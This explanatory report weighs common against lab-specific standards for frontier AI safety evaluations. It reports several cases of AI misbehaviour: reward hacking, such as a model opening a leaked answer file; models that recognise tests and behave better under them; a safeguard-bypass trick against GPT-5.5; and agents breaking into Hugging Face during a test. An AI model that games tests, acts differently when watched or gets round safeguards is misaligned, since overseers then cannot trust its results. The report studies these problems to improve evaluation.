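# Common or Lab-Specific Standards for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations

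## What a frontier safety evaluation is and what a standard can fix

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model has a dangerous capability, behaves dangerously, or has safeguards that work. The companies that train frontier models, called developers or labs, include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They evaluate new models and publish the results in a model report, which some call a model card or system card. Governments also run evaluations through safety institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). So do third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its evidence.

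These groups use different methods. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of developers, reports that current evaluations differ substantially in method, purpose and terminology.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer has just trained a new model and worries about computer crime. Its staff start with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, what steps they would take, and what the AI would add. With help from security experts, they settle on a moderately skilled criminal who wants to break into a mid-sized company's network and lock its files for ransom. Another developer might worry more about a government hacking team, which needs less help but can do more with it, or about a model that carries out the whole attack without human direction, and each of these threats requires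 a different test.

A developer also has to choose what kind of evidence to collect. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common approaches. The one that takes the fewest resources is to compare the new model's scores on standard benchmarks with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A developer can also test the model for one skill that, according to experts, attackers need but lack (a "bottleneck"). Or it can simulate a large part of the attack from end to end, which gives the most direct evidence but takes the most resources. The Forum leaves the choice to the developer, and suggests that the benchmark comparison will usually be enough for a model well behind the frontier.

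The hypothetical developer chooses simulation and builds 40 practice networks, each with hidden weaknesses and a protected file for the model to reach. A rival might instead use a public set of tasks, which saves money and lets outsiders run the same test. However, the model's training data may contain the answers, a problem known as contamination.

The next choice is which version of the model to test. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal can hide an ability that an attacker could draw out by other means. The Forum therefore considers it good practice to keep a version with weaker restrictions for testing only. A developer that tests the release version instead may get a lower score for an equally capable model.

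The model also needs a harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let it carry out a task. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.5 model did better on long cyber tasks when the harness condensed earlier work so that the relevant parts stayed available. Testing the model without that feature would make it look weaker than it is. The effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and two teams can easily differ in how much of it they do.

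Evaluators also choose a budget, which covers the number of attempts, the time, and the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). OpenAI notes that when AISI raised the budget on its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. A score from such a test is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. Minor settings can also change a result, and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, even mentions which company's servers run the model.

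A model's score also depends on how the evaluator counts repeated attempts. Suppose the developer allows five attempts at each of the 40 tasks, and the model succeeds in 50 of the 200 attempts. Its average success rate is 25%. But those successes fall on 24 different tasks, so another common rule, which credits a task if any of the five attempts succeeds, gives 24 out of 40, or 60%. Both figures are correct, but the average describes a criminal who gets one try, while the more generous rule describes one who can easily keep trying.

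Then a member of staff reads the transcripts and finds that in ten of the successful attempts the model simply opened an answer file that the builders had left on the machine by mistake. Evaluators call this reward hacking: getting credit through a shortcut, without doing the work that the test is meant to measure. Suppose those ten attempts account for every success on five of the tasks. Strike them out and the two scores fall to 20% and 47.5%. (Corrections this large do happen. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. For GPT-5.4 its first-pass figure was roughly 13 hours, and it came down to about 6 once METR stopped counting reward-hacked successes.)

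Finally, the developer compares the score with a threshold in its safety framework, its written policy on which test results trigger which precautions. Suppose the developer has decided that a model that solves half the tasks is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. One run of one model gave scores of 60%, 47.5%, 25% and 20%. Only the 60% score would trigger the safeguards, while 47.5% falls just below the threshold and the other two fall well below it.

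Real frameworks often put the threshold in words, which leaves even more to judgement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that its model Astra had met the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework and so required stronger safeguards. By OpenAI's account, a suitably equipped Astra can find previously unknown security holes in "many well-protected systems" and work out how to exploit them, without a human guiding each step. Someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and what test result would show it. Developers also need a baseline for judging how much risk a model adds, such as a world with only search engines or one in which rival models are already out. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats the choice of baseline as an open question that might benefit from harmonised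 practice across the industry.

The last part of an evaluation is the write-up. A model report might give only a score, such as "47.5% on internal cyber tasks". OpenAI recommends that evaluators also state the claim they set out to test, what the tasks involve, the exact system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for distortions such as reward hacking, as far as security and confidentiality allow. With those details, a reader could at least work out why another developer's score of 25% might be more worrying.

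### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

The invented test is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to perform a task. A behaviour evaluation (often called a "propensity" evaluation by specialists) measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it deceives its users or deliberately underperforms. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the protections around a model stop people from misusing it.

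The distinction matters for standards because a good set-up for one kind of test can be a bad set-up for another. A refusal spoils a capability test because it hides what the model can do, whereas a safeguard test measures whether the model refuses. In the Forum's taxonomy, developers typically measure maximum capability before they add guardrails, then test the safeguards afterwards and again whenever they change the protections or give the model a new tool. Safeguard testers also need to act like a determined attacker. To test GPT-5.5, AISI's experts built a custom harness that carried a successful trick for bypassing the safeguards from one exchange to the next, and the trick worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. A tester who only typed in malicious requests one at a time could have missed it.

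Some capability evaluations measure people. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model and a control group attempts it with ordinary resources such as web search, and the gap between them estimates how much the model helps. Guidance on these studies is still taking shape: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, opened a first draft to public comment on 24 November. ("SI" is superintelligence.)

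Behaviour is the hardest of these to test, because the model may recognise the test. The evaluator Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring. But in 52% of those samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. It is therefore hard to tell how far the good behaviour would carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI's playbook expressly leaves open how outside evaluators should test behaviour, so a standard that works for capability would not automatically work for behaviour.

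### Four things a standard can fix

People who argue about "a standard for evaluations" can mean different things. A standard can fix what developers report, how they run a test, which tasks they use, or what score triggers action. The invented cyber evaluation shows how much remains undecided when a standard fixes only one of these.

| Layer | A rule that would fix it | What developers could still choose |
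|---|---|---|
| What they report | Every model report states the tasks, model version, harness, budget and scoring rule | Everything about the test itself |
| How they run a test | Five attempts per task, 100 million tokens per attempt, a listed harness, transcripts read for reward hacking | The tasks and the threshold |
| Which tasks they use | Everyone uses the same 40 practice networks | Model version, harness, budget, scoring and threshold |
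| What score triggers action | Extra safeguards at half the tasks solved | How hard the tasks are and how hard anyone tries |

A reporting standard specifies what a report must disclose, whatever test the developer ran. A test standard specifies the tasks, settings and scoring, so it covers both middle rows of the table. A rule about thresholds goes further, because it settles how much danger is acceptable as well as how to measure it.

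Developers can agree on one layer and still differ on the others. Two developers may use the same 40 networks but give their models very different budgets, so that their scores look comparable but are not. Real tests have this problem too, and the Forum lists among the weaknesses of benchmarks that developers may implement and score the same one inconsistently. Developers may also use the same report form for entirely different tests. A reader can then see why the results differ but not which model is more dangerous. Two developers may even share an identically worded threshold and disagree about whether a given model has reached it.

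A test's comparability and validity can conflict. Comparability means that a difference between two results reflects the models and not how evaluators tested them. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A fixed harness helps with comparability because it removes one possible explanation for a gap in scores. But it may suit one model and hinder another, which makes the test a less valid measure of what the second model can do. OpenAI advises using a shared set-up to compare models and the strongest credible set-up to find out what a model can do. This is sensible, but it means that one test will not always serve both purposes.

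Four kinds of organisation write such rules. Formal standards bodies, such as ISO and IEC, publish technical standards that experts agree through a set procedure, and NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* outlines a possible text for one. Government institutes issue voluntary guidance, such as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft on running benchmarks and reporting the results. Industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum document their members' practices. Regulators can make rules binding, although a binding rule need not prescribe a test. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies get the power to verify their claims.

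Pressure for more uniformity grew in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for coordinated evaluation and reporting, and on 30 November its *People must remain in control of the future* offered a starting point for shared safety standards. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published between the two, is more cautious about compulsion. The institute wants to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, but says it is not seeking to mandate requirements.

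### The question

Would one adequate format that all developers use to evaluate models and report the results improve safety more than several stronger formats whose results nobody can easily compare?

"Adequate" here means good enough to act on. The test would normally detect the dangerous ability in a model that has it, and the report would give a competent outsider enough information to check the conclusion. An adequate format can still fall well short of the best one. A stronger format finds more of what a model can do or resembles the real threat more closely.

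An approach to standards is better for safety if it leads to fewer mistakes about which models to release, restrict or protect, counted across all developers and not only the one with the best tests. Missed dangers and false alarms both count as mistakes. Delay matters too, because a sound result that arrives after a harmful release is too late to inform that decision. When results are incompatible, evaluators can attempt translation, which means restating a result from one evaluation so that it can be compared with a result from another. The less work translation takes, the weaker the case for making everyone use the same format.

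Supporters of a common standard want developers to run the same tests in the same way and report the results in the same format. Others want each developer to design its own evaluations, because they expect tests fitted to a particular model and threat to find dangers that a common test would miss. An intermediate proposal would standardise what developers report but let them choose their tests.

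## The case for one common evaluation and reporting format

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives the fullest plan for common tests in his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants the United States to set up a single standards body that would write the tests and help run them. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that polices American brokers under federal oversight.

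Under the plan, the body chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores high enough on them counts as "Frontier-class". The developer shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release, and the body tests it for dangerous skills in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around its guardrails. New tests replace stale ones, perhaps every three months. Developers help to design the early tests, but the body later writes its own and keeps them secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Participation is voluntary at first. Once the tests have proved effective, a model must pass them before its developer can deploy it in the US.

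Hassabis would therefore standardize the tasks, how to run them, and the result that blocks a release. For reporting, he would only encourage developers to publish model cards with technical details.

Rival labs support the general idea. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all want outsiders to test frontier models before release, under one US-led system instead of differing state and national rules. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that their companies hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027.

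### Common tests and common principles

Many people who call for "common standards" ask for less than Hassabis does. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland and other signatories, national leaders want companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to coordinate common standards. But they name no test, score or report form, so two developers could do everything the leaders ask and still run entirely different evaluations. (The Finnish copy lists leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries a day later, and the statement remained open to others.)

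It is less clear whether OpenAI's September proposal supports a single common format. OpenAI wants a mechanism for "complementary" national and international standards, which would fit together but need not be identical, along with common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. According to Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, the common measurements would classify incidents and help companies track and report alignment problems, both in test settings and in the real world. A shared scale for incidents would help people judge how serious an event was, but not how dangerous a new model is before anything has gone wrong.

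Two days later Altman went further, telling the UN Security Council that he wanted common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). At the same meeting Amodei asked for common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). As reported, neither request specifies whether everyone would run the same tasks.

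In its October post, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. It proposes voluntary good practice in response. Government institutes have already done something similar among themselves. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces the first best practice guidance from the ten-member Network. The guidance covers how to evaluate models well but does not provide a common set of tests.

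| Who | What would be the same for every developer | Could two developers still run different tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, July | The tests, the way to run them and the pass mark | Only in addition to the common ones |
| Joint statement, September | A duty to test and to admit independent evaluators | Yes |
| OpenAI, September | Measurements and reporting protocols for incidents | Depends on the national standards |
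| Altman and Amodei at the UN, September | Standards for testing capabilities and risks | Depends on how detailed the standards are |
| AISI, October | Good practice, by agreement | Yes |

Only Hassabis's plan clearly amounts to a full common format. The others are evidence that leaders want more uniformity, but not all of them show support for common tests.

### Comparing one developer's model with another's

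Suppose two new models are about to come out, and a government agency has enough staff to examine only one closely this month. It wants to choose the more dangerous one. It can't do that by comparing scores of 47.5% and 25% from two different sets of practice networks, but it could if both models had taken the same test.

Altman gave the Security Council this reason. He wants common standards so that countries can compare evidence and verify compliance, as Stanciuc reports.

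Comparison also matters for deciding who has to follow the rules. Hassabis's proposed body would cover every model above a certain benchmark score, regardless of its country of origin or whether it was openly released, and would exempt smaller models. If developers could choose their own benchmarks, they could in effect decide whether they were covered.

Comparisons between models matter to people who have to divide their attention or restrictions among several models, such as regulators and safety institutes. They also matter to a developer that judges the risk of its own model against what rivals already offer. Many other decisions do not need a comparison. A developer that wants to know whether its new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen needs a good test of that model, and its rivals' scores add little.

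### Choosing the flattering test

A developer that designs its own evaluation makes many choices that have no single right answer, and the release of its product depends on the result. This can bias those choices even if nobody cheats.

In a hypothetical case, a developer must add safeguards if a model scores 50% or more, and a perfect test would give its new model 55%. Real tests are noisy, and the developer has five reasonable set-ups whose scores vary independently around the true one with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the developer picks one set-up in advance, it will wrongly put the model below 50% about 31% of the time. If it tries all five and reports the lowest score, it will do so about 84% of the time. Staff could end up choosing the convenient set-up even if they could defend each of the five in good faith.

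A common test takes that choice away from the company, which brings the error rate back down to 31% if the common test is about as good as the others. This is probably the best argument for a common floor. But if the company had to publish all five results and act on the average, it would miss the danger only about 13% of the time, because the errors partly cancel. So a rule against hiding results could do more good than a rule about which test to run, if somebody could discover the hidden results.

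A developer that runs a common test itself could also manipulate it, by making little effort to elicit the model's capabilities or by training the model on the tasks. The body Hassabis proposes would address both problems by taking part in the testing and eventually keeping its tasks secret. His proposal has a weaker safeguard against a company holding down its model's benchmark score to avoid the duties of a "Frontier Lab", which depend on that score. He hopes the label will carry enough prestige to make companies want it.

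Fresh tests make it harder to compare models evaluated in different rounds, such as January and July. To compare them, the body would need to run old models on the new tests or keep some tasks from one round to the next, and the longer it keeps a task, the more likely that task is to leak.

### One format for outside evaluators

Calls for outside evaluation multiplied in the autumn of 2026. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes several from a few days in September. OpenAI backed a US House bill that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their work, Amodei proposed giving such teams "employee-like access", and Elon Musk wanted leading American and Chinese companies to test one another's models. At the end of the month, six companies signed a White House plan that centres on independent audits and internal controls (Duball,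 *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

To find fault with a developer's tests, these evaluators first have to learn what the terms mean, how the harness runs, how the logs record each attempt and what counts as a success. If every developer has its own format, an evaluator who moves from one company to the next has to start again. Musk named four American companies and "three or four" Chinese ones, so each company would have to learn six or seven rival formats instead of one common format.

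A common format would also save time. Hassabis allows reviewers at most 30 days, and a team that spends ten of them getting unfamiliar tools to run has a third less time to look for danger. The smallest teams would gain the most. The leaders who signed the September statement want countries in every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, but an institute with a handful of staff has little hope of mastering every developer's system.

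A common format would save evaluators only part of the work, though. They would still have to understand each model and its safeguards, which differ even when the tests are similar. And an embedded evaluator who checks whether staff follow the company's safety rules needs knowledge of the company more than knowledge of the test.

### Checking a promise to slow down

On 12 September Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the sentiment, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Altman later told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again.

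A company that slows down falls behind if its rivals do not, so each has good reason to check on the others. Suppose five companies agree not to exceed a certain level of capability until they can show that their safeguards work. If each uses its own test, all five can report that they are still below the limit, and nobody can contradict them. A company that suspects the others of exceeding the limit may then exceed it too. With a shared measure, the companies could at least tell who had broken the agreement.

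Hassabis thinks his standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the risks became serious enough. The September statement suggests an international institution that could bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. It could do this only if states agreed on how to tell when a model had crossed one.

In its November essay, OpenAI says it wants to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and his co-author Greg Brockman want labs to agree on the limits and to require safeguards before each step up. OpenAI has proposed perplexity as the measure, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has urged rival labs to adopt it, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

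Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The tester notes the probability *p* that it gave to the token that really did come next, and combines these over all *N* tokens:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/*N*) × the sum of log₂ *p*)

A model that gave every correct token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4. Lower is better.

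Even a measure as simple as perplexity needs a common standard, because developers split text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with the base-2 logarithms of their probabilities adding up to −500, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first model has a perplexity of 2^(500/250), or 4. The second has 2^(500/200), or about 5.7, and looks worse although it is just as good. Developers would have to agree on the text and on a unit that does not depend on tokens, such as characters. OpenAI's published figures come from predicting its own code, so a rival could not repeat the measurement without a copy of that code. Perplexity also measures general ability rather than specific skill at cyberattacks or biology, and it cannot show whether safeguards work.

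A shared measure does not help much if the parties can move the limit whenever somebody reaches it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, makes this point about OpenAI's phrase "evolving limits", which he took to mean that there are no limits at all. That reading seems a little harsh, since the company also wants proof of safeguards at each threshold.

A common test is essential for checking promises about what a model can do, but some other promises don't need one. Inspectors could check a pledge to pause a training run by looking at what the computers are doing, and Amodei's embedded evaluators would check whether a company follows the safety practices it has announced.

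### Will "adequate" come to mean "weak"?

If a common test needs every company's agreement, it may end up easy enough for all of them to pass. Developers with poor evaluations would have a reason to resist a demanding test, and governments that want an agreement might give in. The agreed test could then have a lenient pass mark or miss dangerous abilities.

A standard with good tests can also be weak if nothing happens to a company that fails them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluation could end up as a "checkbox exercise". She thinks it needs a duty to fix whatever the evaluators find, a way to tell outsiders about failures and a clear division of responsibilities, along with measurement standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly argues that the G7 governments should accept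 the common framework AI companies offered them, but bring in government and civil society and make the results enforceable. Hassabis's plan would meet much of this objection only once it became mandatory, because a model that failed could then not enter the US market.

A common test can also be weak because of its timing. Stanciuc notes that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. A review in the last 30 days before release cannot prevent harm that a model does during development, the period that AISI worries about.

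Supporters of a common format can reply that a standard sets a minimum and does not forbid anyone to do more. A developer that keeps all its own tests and adds the common one will still find every danger it would have found before, and perhaps some others. A company with poor evaluations will have to improve. But the argument holds only if developers keep their own tests and still have a reason to act on them.

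### When the minimum crowds out the rest

Money and specialist time are limited, so the common test may replace some of the developer's own work. Suppose a developer has 600 specialist working days before a release. If its own evaluations used all 600, they would catch a certain dangerous ability 80% of the time. A new common test catches it 60% of the time. The table shows, with invented figures, what happens when the common test takes some of those days, assuming that the two sets of tests have independent errors.

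| Days for the common test | Days left for the developer's own tests | Own tests catch it | At least one catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no standard) | 600 | 80% | 80% |
| 200 | 400 | 70% | 88% |
| 400 | 200 | 40% | 76% |

In the middle row, both tests miss the danger 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.3), so the standard has helped. In the last row, both miss it 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6), so the developer is worse at finding danger than before the standard. The loss is larger if the two sets of tests tend to miss the same things. A careless developer that had hardly tested would still improve, so the overall effect depends on how many developers of each kind there are.

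Under Hassabis's proposal, the standards body would pay for the common tests, mostly with money from industry. This would help with computing costs but perhaps less with staffing, because the body would probably hire from the same pool of specialists as the labs, and each lab's staff would still have to prepare the model for review.

Companies may also focus on the minimum and neglect other tests. If customers, journalists and officials look only at the common score, a safety team will find it hard to justify spending on a test that nobody outside the company will read about.

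The law could do the most damage if it gave a safe harbour, or protection from liability or penalties, to every developer whose model passed the common tests. A developer that kept testing after it passed might discover a danger that the common tests had missed. It would then have to delay its product, or release it knowing of the danger and hope that the protection held up in court. A developer that stopped testing as soon as it passed would avoid that choice, so the law would reward the less careful company.

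Lawmakers can avoid this by making a pass necessary for release but not a complete defence, and by requiring developers to act on any danger they know about. They would also need to stop developers from deliberately avoiding such knowledge, perhaps by requiring some testing beyond the common minimum. Hassabis does not discuss what a pass would mean for liability. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists pre-release safety evidence and liability as separate gaps in regulation. Keeping them separate is sensible, because a company that produced the required evidence may still have been careless.

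## The case for evaluations designed by each developer

People who favour developer-designed evaluations think the evidence behind a release should come mainly from tests that the developer built for its own model, even if nobody can then compare the results with a rival's. Few of them would forbid developers to share a test. A common minimum does the most harm when it replaces better tests, and they think a developer's own tests are much better, because the developer knows how it trained its model, which tools the model handles well and what customers do with it.

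### Fitting the test to the model

Suppose every developer must run the 40 practice networks from the earlier example in the same harness. Company A trained its model with similar tools, and the model solves 55% of the tasks. Company B trained its model to keep notes in files, which the shared harness does not allow, and the model solves 35%. When each company uses a harness that suits its own model, Company A's model solves 57% and Company B's solves 60%. If models that score 50% or more need extra safeguards, the common test leaves the more capable model without them. Nobody could detect this error from the common scores, since both companies followed the rules.

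The figures are invented, but OpenAI warns of the same mistake in its May 2026 playbook. It advises evaluators to choose a set-up that suits the claim they want to support, and divides those claims into three kinds.

| Claim | Set-up it needs | What goes wrong with another set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation: this model can do tasks of a certain type | The best harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have | A plain harness makes the model look weaker than it is |
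| Controlled comparison: model A outperforms model B | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with one harness or a small set chosen in advance | The gap may come from the harness |
| Safeguard robustness: the protections hold against a certain attacker | The strongest attack that this attacker could credibly mount | The result covers only weaker attacks |

An evaluator who wants strong elicitation should keep improving the set-up for as long as the score keeps rising. Doing this for some models but not others would make a controlled comparison unfair. Tailoring matters in safeguard tests because a method that gets past one company's filters may not work against another's.

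Attackers also differ in what they can spend. OpenAI therefore suggests reporting the expected cost of each success where a test allows repeated attempts. If a model succeeds in only 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $5, an attacker pays about $250 per success, which a criminal gang could easily afford. A test shared by all developers that allowed only five attempts would usually record no success for this model.

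Developers also have different users. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends that evaluations balance standardisation and customisation to allow for different languages, cultures and uses. A company with many customers in India has good reason to test its safeguards in Hindi, which a common test might leave out.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how much a uniform set-up can hide. To find out how well a model can tell tests from real use, they showed it transcripts of both and asked questions such as whether the conversation came from a benchmark or a live product. Their score, AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

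An earlier team had picked five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. Li and colleagues instead searched a pool of 20 questions for the best set of up to five for each model, then checked each choice on transcripts they had kept out of the search. The uniform questions understated the ability by up to 0.08, a large error given that the 12 models in their main study differed by only 0.13 from worst to best. For GPT-5.4 the uniform questions worked about as well as the tailored ones, but nobody could have known beforehand which models they would suit.

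But the remedy in this study was itself a common procedure, since every model got the same pool of questions and the same search. A standard for dangerous capabilities could likewise specify what evaluators must try and when they may stop, while letting the final set-up differ between models.

OpenAI also accepts common standards alongside tailored tests. It praises METR's time-horizon measurements as a good use of a fixed set-up. METR gives models the same tasks and scoring, uses a small set of harnesses, and retested models when it changed its software. OpenAI also asks outside evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its coding tool, as a "common floor". It concedes that a custom harness for every task and system would be ideal but impractical, and it hopes its advice will inform national and international standards. The Network takes a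 similar view. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the Network advises evaluators to choose settings based on whether they want to measure a model's best possible performance or its likely performance in ordinary use.

Tailoring an evaluation to its own models lets a developer run a revealing test but doesn't give it a motive to run one. Outside evaluators have less to lose from a high score, and they can acquire some of the developer's knowledge. OpenAI, for example, now gives them specific advice on how to get the best performance from its models.

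### Tests that everyone knows

Developers soon start optimizing for a test that they all have to take, and this can happen without any wish to cheat. Anthropic first reported in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a well-known reasoning test, then corrected this to say that it had also trained on the public test puzzles. The published scores were still informative because they came from a semi-private set of puzzles on which Anthropic had not trained. A common test can remain useful despite this kind of training if somebody withholds part of it.

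The programming test SWE-bench Verified had no such reserve. It consists of 500 problems from public software projects, and developers routinely quoted their scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked for leaks. It had GPT-5 prompt three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over 15 turns per problem, varying its approach to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the instructions did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's history.

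OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026 and recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. Leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some graders rejected correct programs, and others passed incomplete ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

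Leakage is a particular risk of well-known tests, but any test can contain broken tasks. Three experts had reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and OpenAI still found serious flaws in 59% of the 138 hard problems it later audited. A developer's private test, written in a hurry before a launch, could easily be as bad. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro, which another company had built, because many of its tasks were public, but no rival can audit OpenAI's private tests. Well-known tests probably stop being useful sooner, but outsiders are more likely to find their flaws.

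The damage from a leak depends on what the test measures. If the answers to a hacking test leak, models look more dangerous than they are, causing false alarms. If a test of honesty leaks, a developer can train its model to be honest on those questions, making it look safer than it is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries about this second mistake. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but she finds it hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game them.

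A developer's own tests share this problem, and may have it worse, since the people who write them may work alongside the people who train the model. An outside body can keep its questions secret from the company, as Hassabis proposes. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) gives the example of AILuminate, a safety test that the industry consortium MLCommons runs privately, with spare sets of prompts to rotate in. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The partners in that project published their method but no score for the Google model, so they showed that such secrecy is feasible but not how well the test works.

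Even a secret test can become too easy as models improve. In June 2026 METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, so it had to rely partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. A common test becomes too easy for every developer at about the same time, and they may have to wait for a committee to agree on a harder one. A developer with its own test can add harder tasks as soon as scores approach the top.

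That freedom is useful only if developers keep their tests up to date, which they do not always do. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that its own test of whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign appeared to be saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to show further progress.

Models can also find loopholes that the test's designers overlooked. NIST warns that models may have learned reward hacking during training, so evaluators need to look for shortcuts in their tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that models increasingly cheat on tests, although the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. A loophole in a common test could distort every developer's results, but evaluators would have to find and close it only once.

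### When the model recognises the test

A test can give misleading results if the model recognises it and changes its behaviour, even if the model doesn't know any of the answers. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) examined this with a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The comparison covers a single task, and peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative.

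Developers see signs of the problem in their own tests too. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Awareness of the test appeared to shape something the model did in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audits, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for the better. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), of Apollo and OpenAI, likewise report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of a test has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

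Models can recognise a test without having seen it before, which weakens the argument for favouring private tests over a common one because they are unfamiliar. Li and colleagues found that all 12 of their models could tell tests from real use well above chance, with AUROC scores from 0.76 to 0.89, and that the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. They studied 13 benchmarks on subjects ranging from general knowledge to hacking. On a subset of these, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered "evaluation" more than 83% of the time on average. The researchers asked the models directly, so the figures show whether models can recognise a test, not how often they do so unprompted. A developer's private test will probably also look like a test if its staff write it in the usual way.

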